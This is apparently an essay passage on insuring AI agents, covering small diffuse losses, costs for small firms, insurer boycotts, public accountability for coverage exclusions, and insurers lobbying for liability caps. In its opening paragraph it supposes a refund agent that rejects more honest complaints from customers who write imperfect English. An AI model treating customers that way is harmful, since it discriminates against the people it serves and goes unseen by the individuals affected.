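Some serious harms never lead to an insurance claim. Suppose the refund agent rejects more honest complaints from customers who write in imperfect English, and 5,000 of them lose $40 each. They lose $200,000 in total, but hardly anyone would sue over $40, and no customer can see how the agent treated the others. An insurer that rewards the shop for paying fewer mistaken refunds may make the discrimination worse. Lost privacy is similar, because people may never learn who used their data. Damage spread across society, such as declining trust in what companies tell their customers, may have no identifiable victim.

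Ben-Shahar and Logue suggest that insurance could cover some consumer losses that are too small to take to court. Their example is eBay Motors, which repays defrauded car buyers up to $50,000. It charges sellers for the programme, can charge those with bad records more, and can expel those who cheat. A payment platform could similarly protect customers whose refunds an agent wrongly refused. But customers would first have to notice the error, and returning $40 would not adequately address discrimination. To deal with discrimination, a public authority must be able to test agents and impose penalties without waiting for a claim.

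Insurers' requirements may also shut out small firms. A $30,000 test adds three cents to the cost of each refund at a company that pays a million refunds a year, but $3 at a shop that pays 10,000. According to CSIS, most specialist coverage does not extend to businesses that only use other companies' models, a group that includes most small American businesses. A vendor could pay for one test of a standard setup, so that each shop would only have to prove it had kept the approved settings. The state could create a shared pool for firms that every insurer refuses, with higher charges for careless firms.

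A mutual owned by large developers might also try to keep a smaller competitor from joining. Trout notes that American insurers are exempt from much of federal competition law, but not from the ban on boycotts, so a mutual could not exclude a company arbitrarily.

Insurers are also deciding for themselves which uses of AI to exclude from coverage, although CSIS acknowledges that they are not democratically accountable and need not consider the public interest. State insurance regulators mainly check that insurers can pay claims and treat customers fairly. By contrast, elected governments made the decision in 2012 when the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for most tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major ports refused uninsured tankers, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

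CSIS defends insurers' role by arguing that Congress has often passed detailed technology laws too late or not at all. This is a good reason to let private bodies draft rules quickly, but not to deny the public a say afterwards. Private bodies also write American fire codes, which have no legal force until states and cities adopt them. CSIS wants state insurance commissioners to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be before more exclusions take effect. Lawmakers could also require insurers to publish their conditions and explain refusals.

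Having governments direct insurers would not necessarily make agents safer. China's March 2026 guidelines direct its insurers to help speed up the adoption of new technology.

Insurers can also reduce their claims by lobbying for less liability. Suppose accidents involving AI agents cost insurers $10 million a year in damages. A safety rule that halves the number of accidents and a legal cap that halves the damages would each save them $5 million until premiums adjusted. The cap requires no inspectors, but it leaves victims to bear the other $5 million. Avraham and Porat warn that insurers often cut their own costs by shifting losses to policyholders or victims instead of reducing those losses.

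Insurers sometimes lobby for stricter rules, as American car insurers did when they campaigned for compulsory airbags. Liability insurers would have nothing to sell if a law abolished liability, so they are more likely to want liability that is predictable and limited. When insurers propose a cap on liability, lawmakers could require them to publish the claims data behind it. Lawmakers could also consult the health insurers and public programmes that would pay some of the victims' bills.
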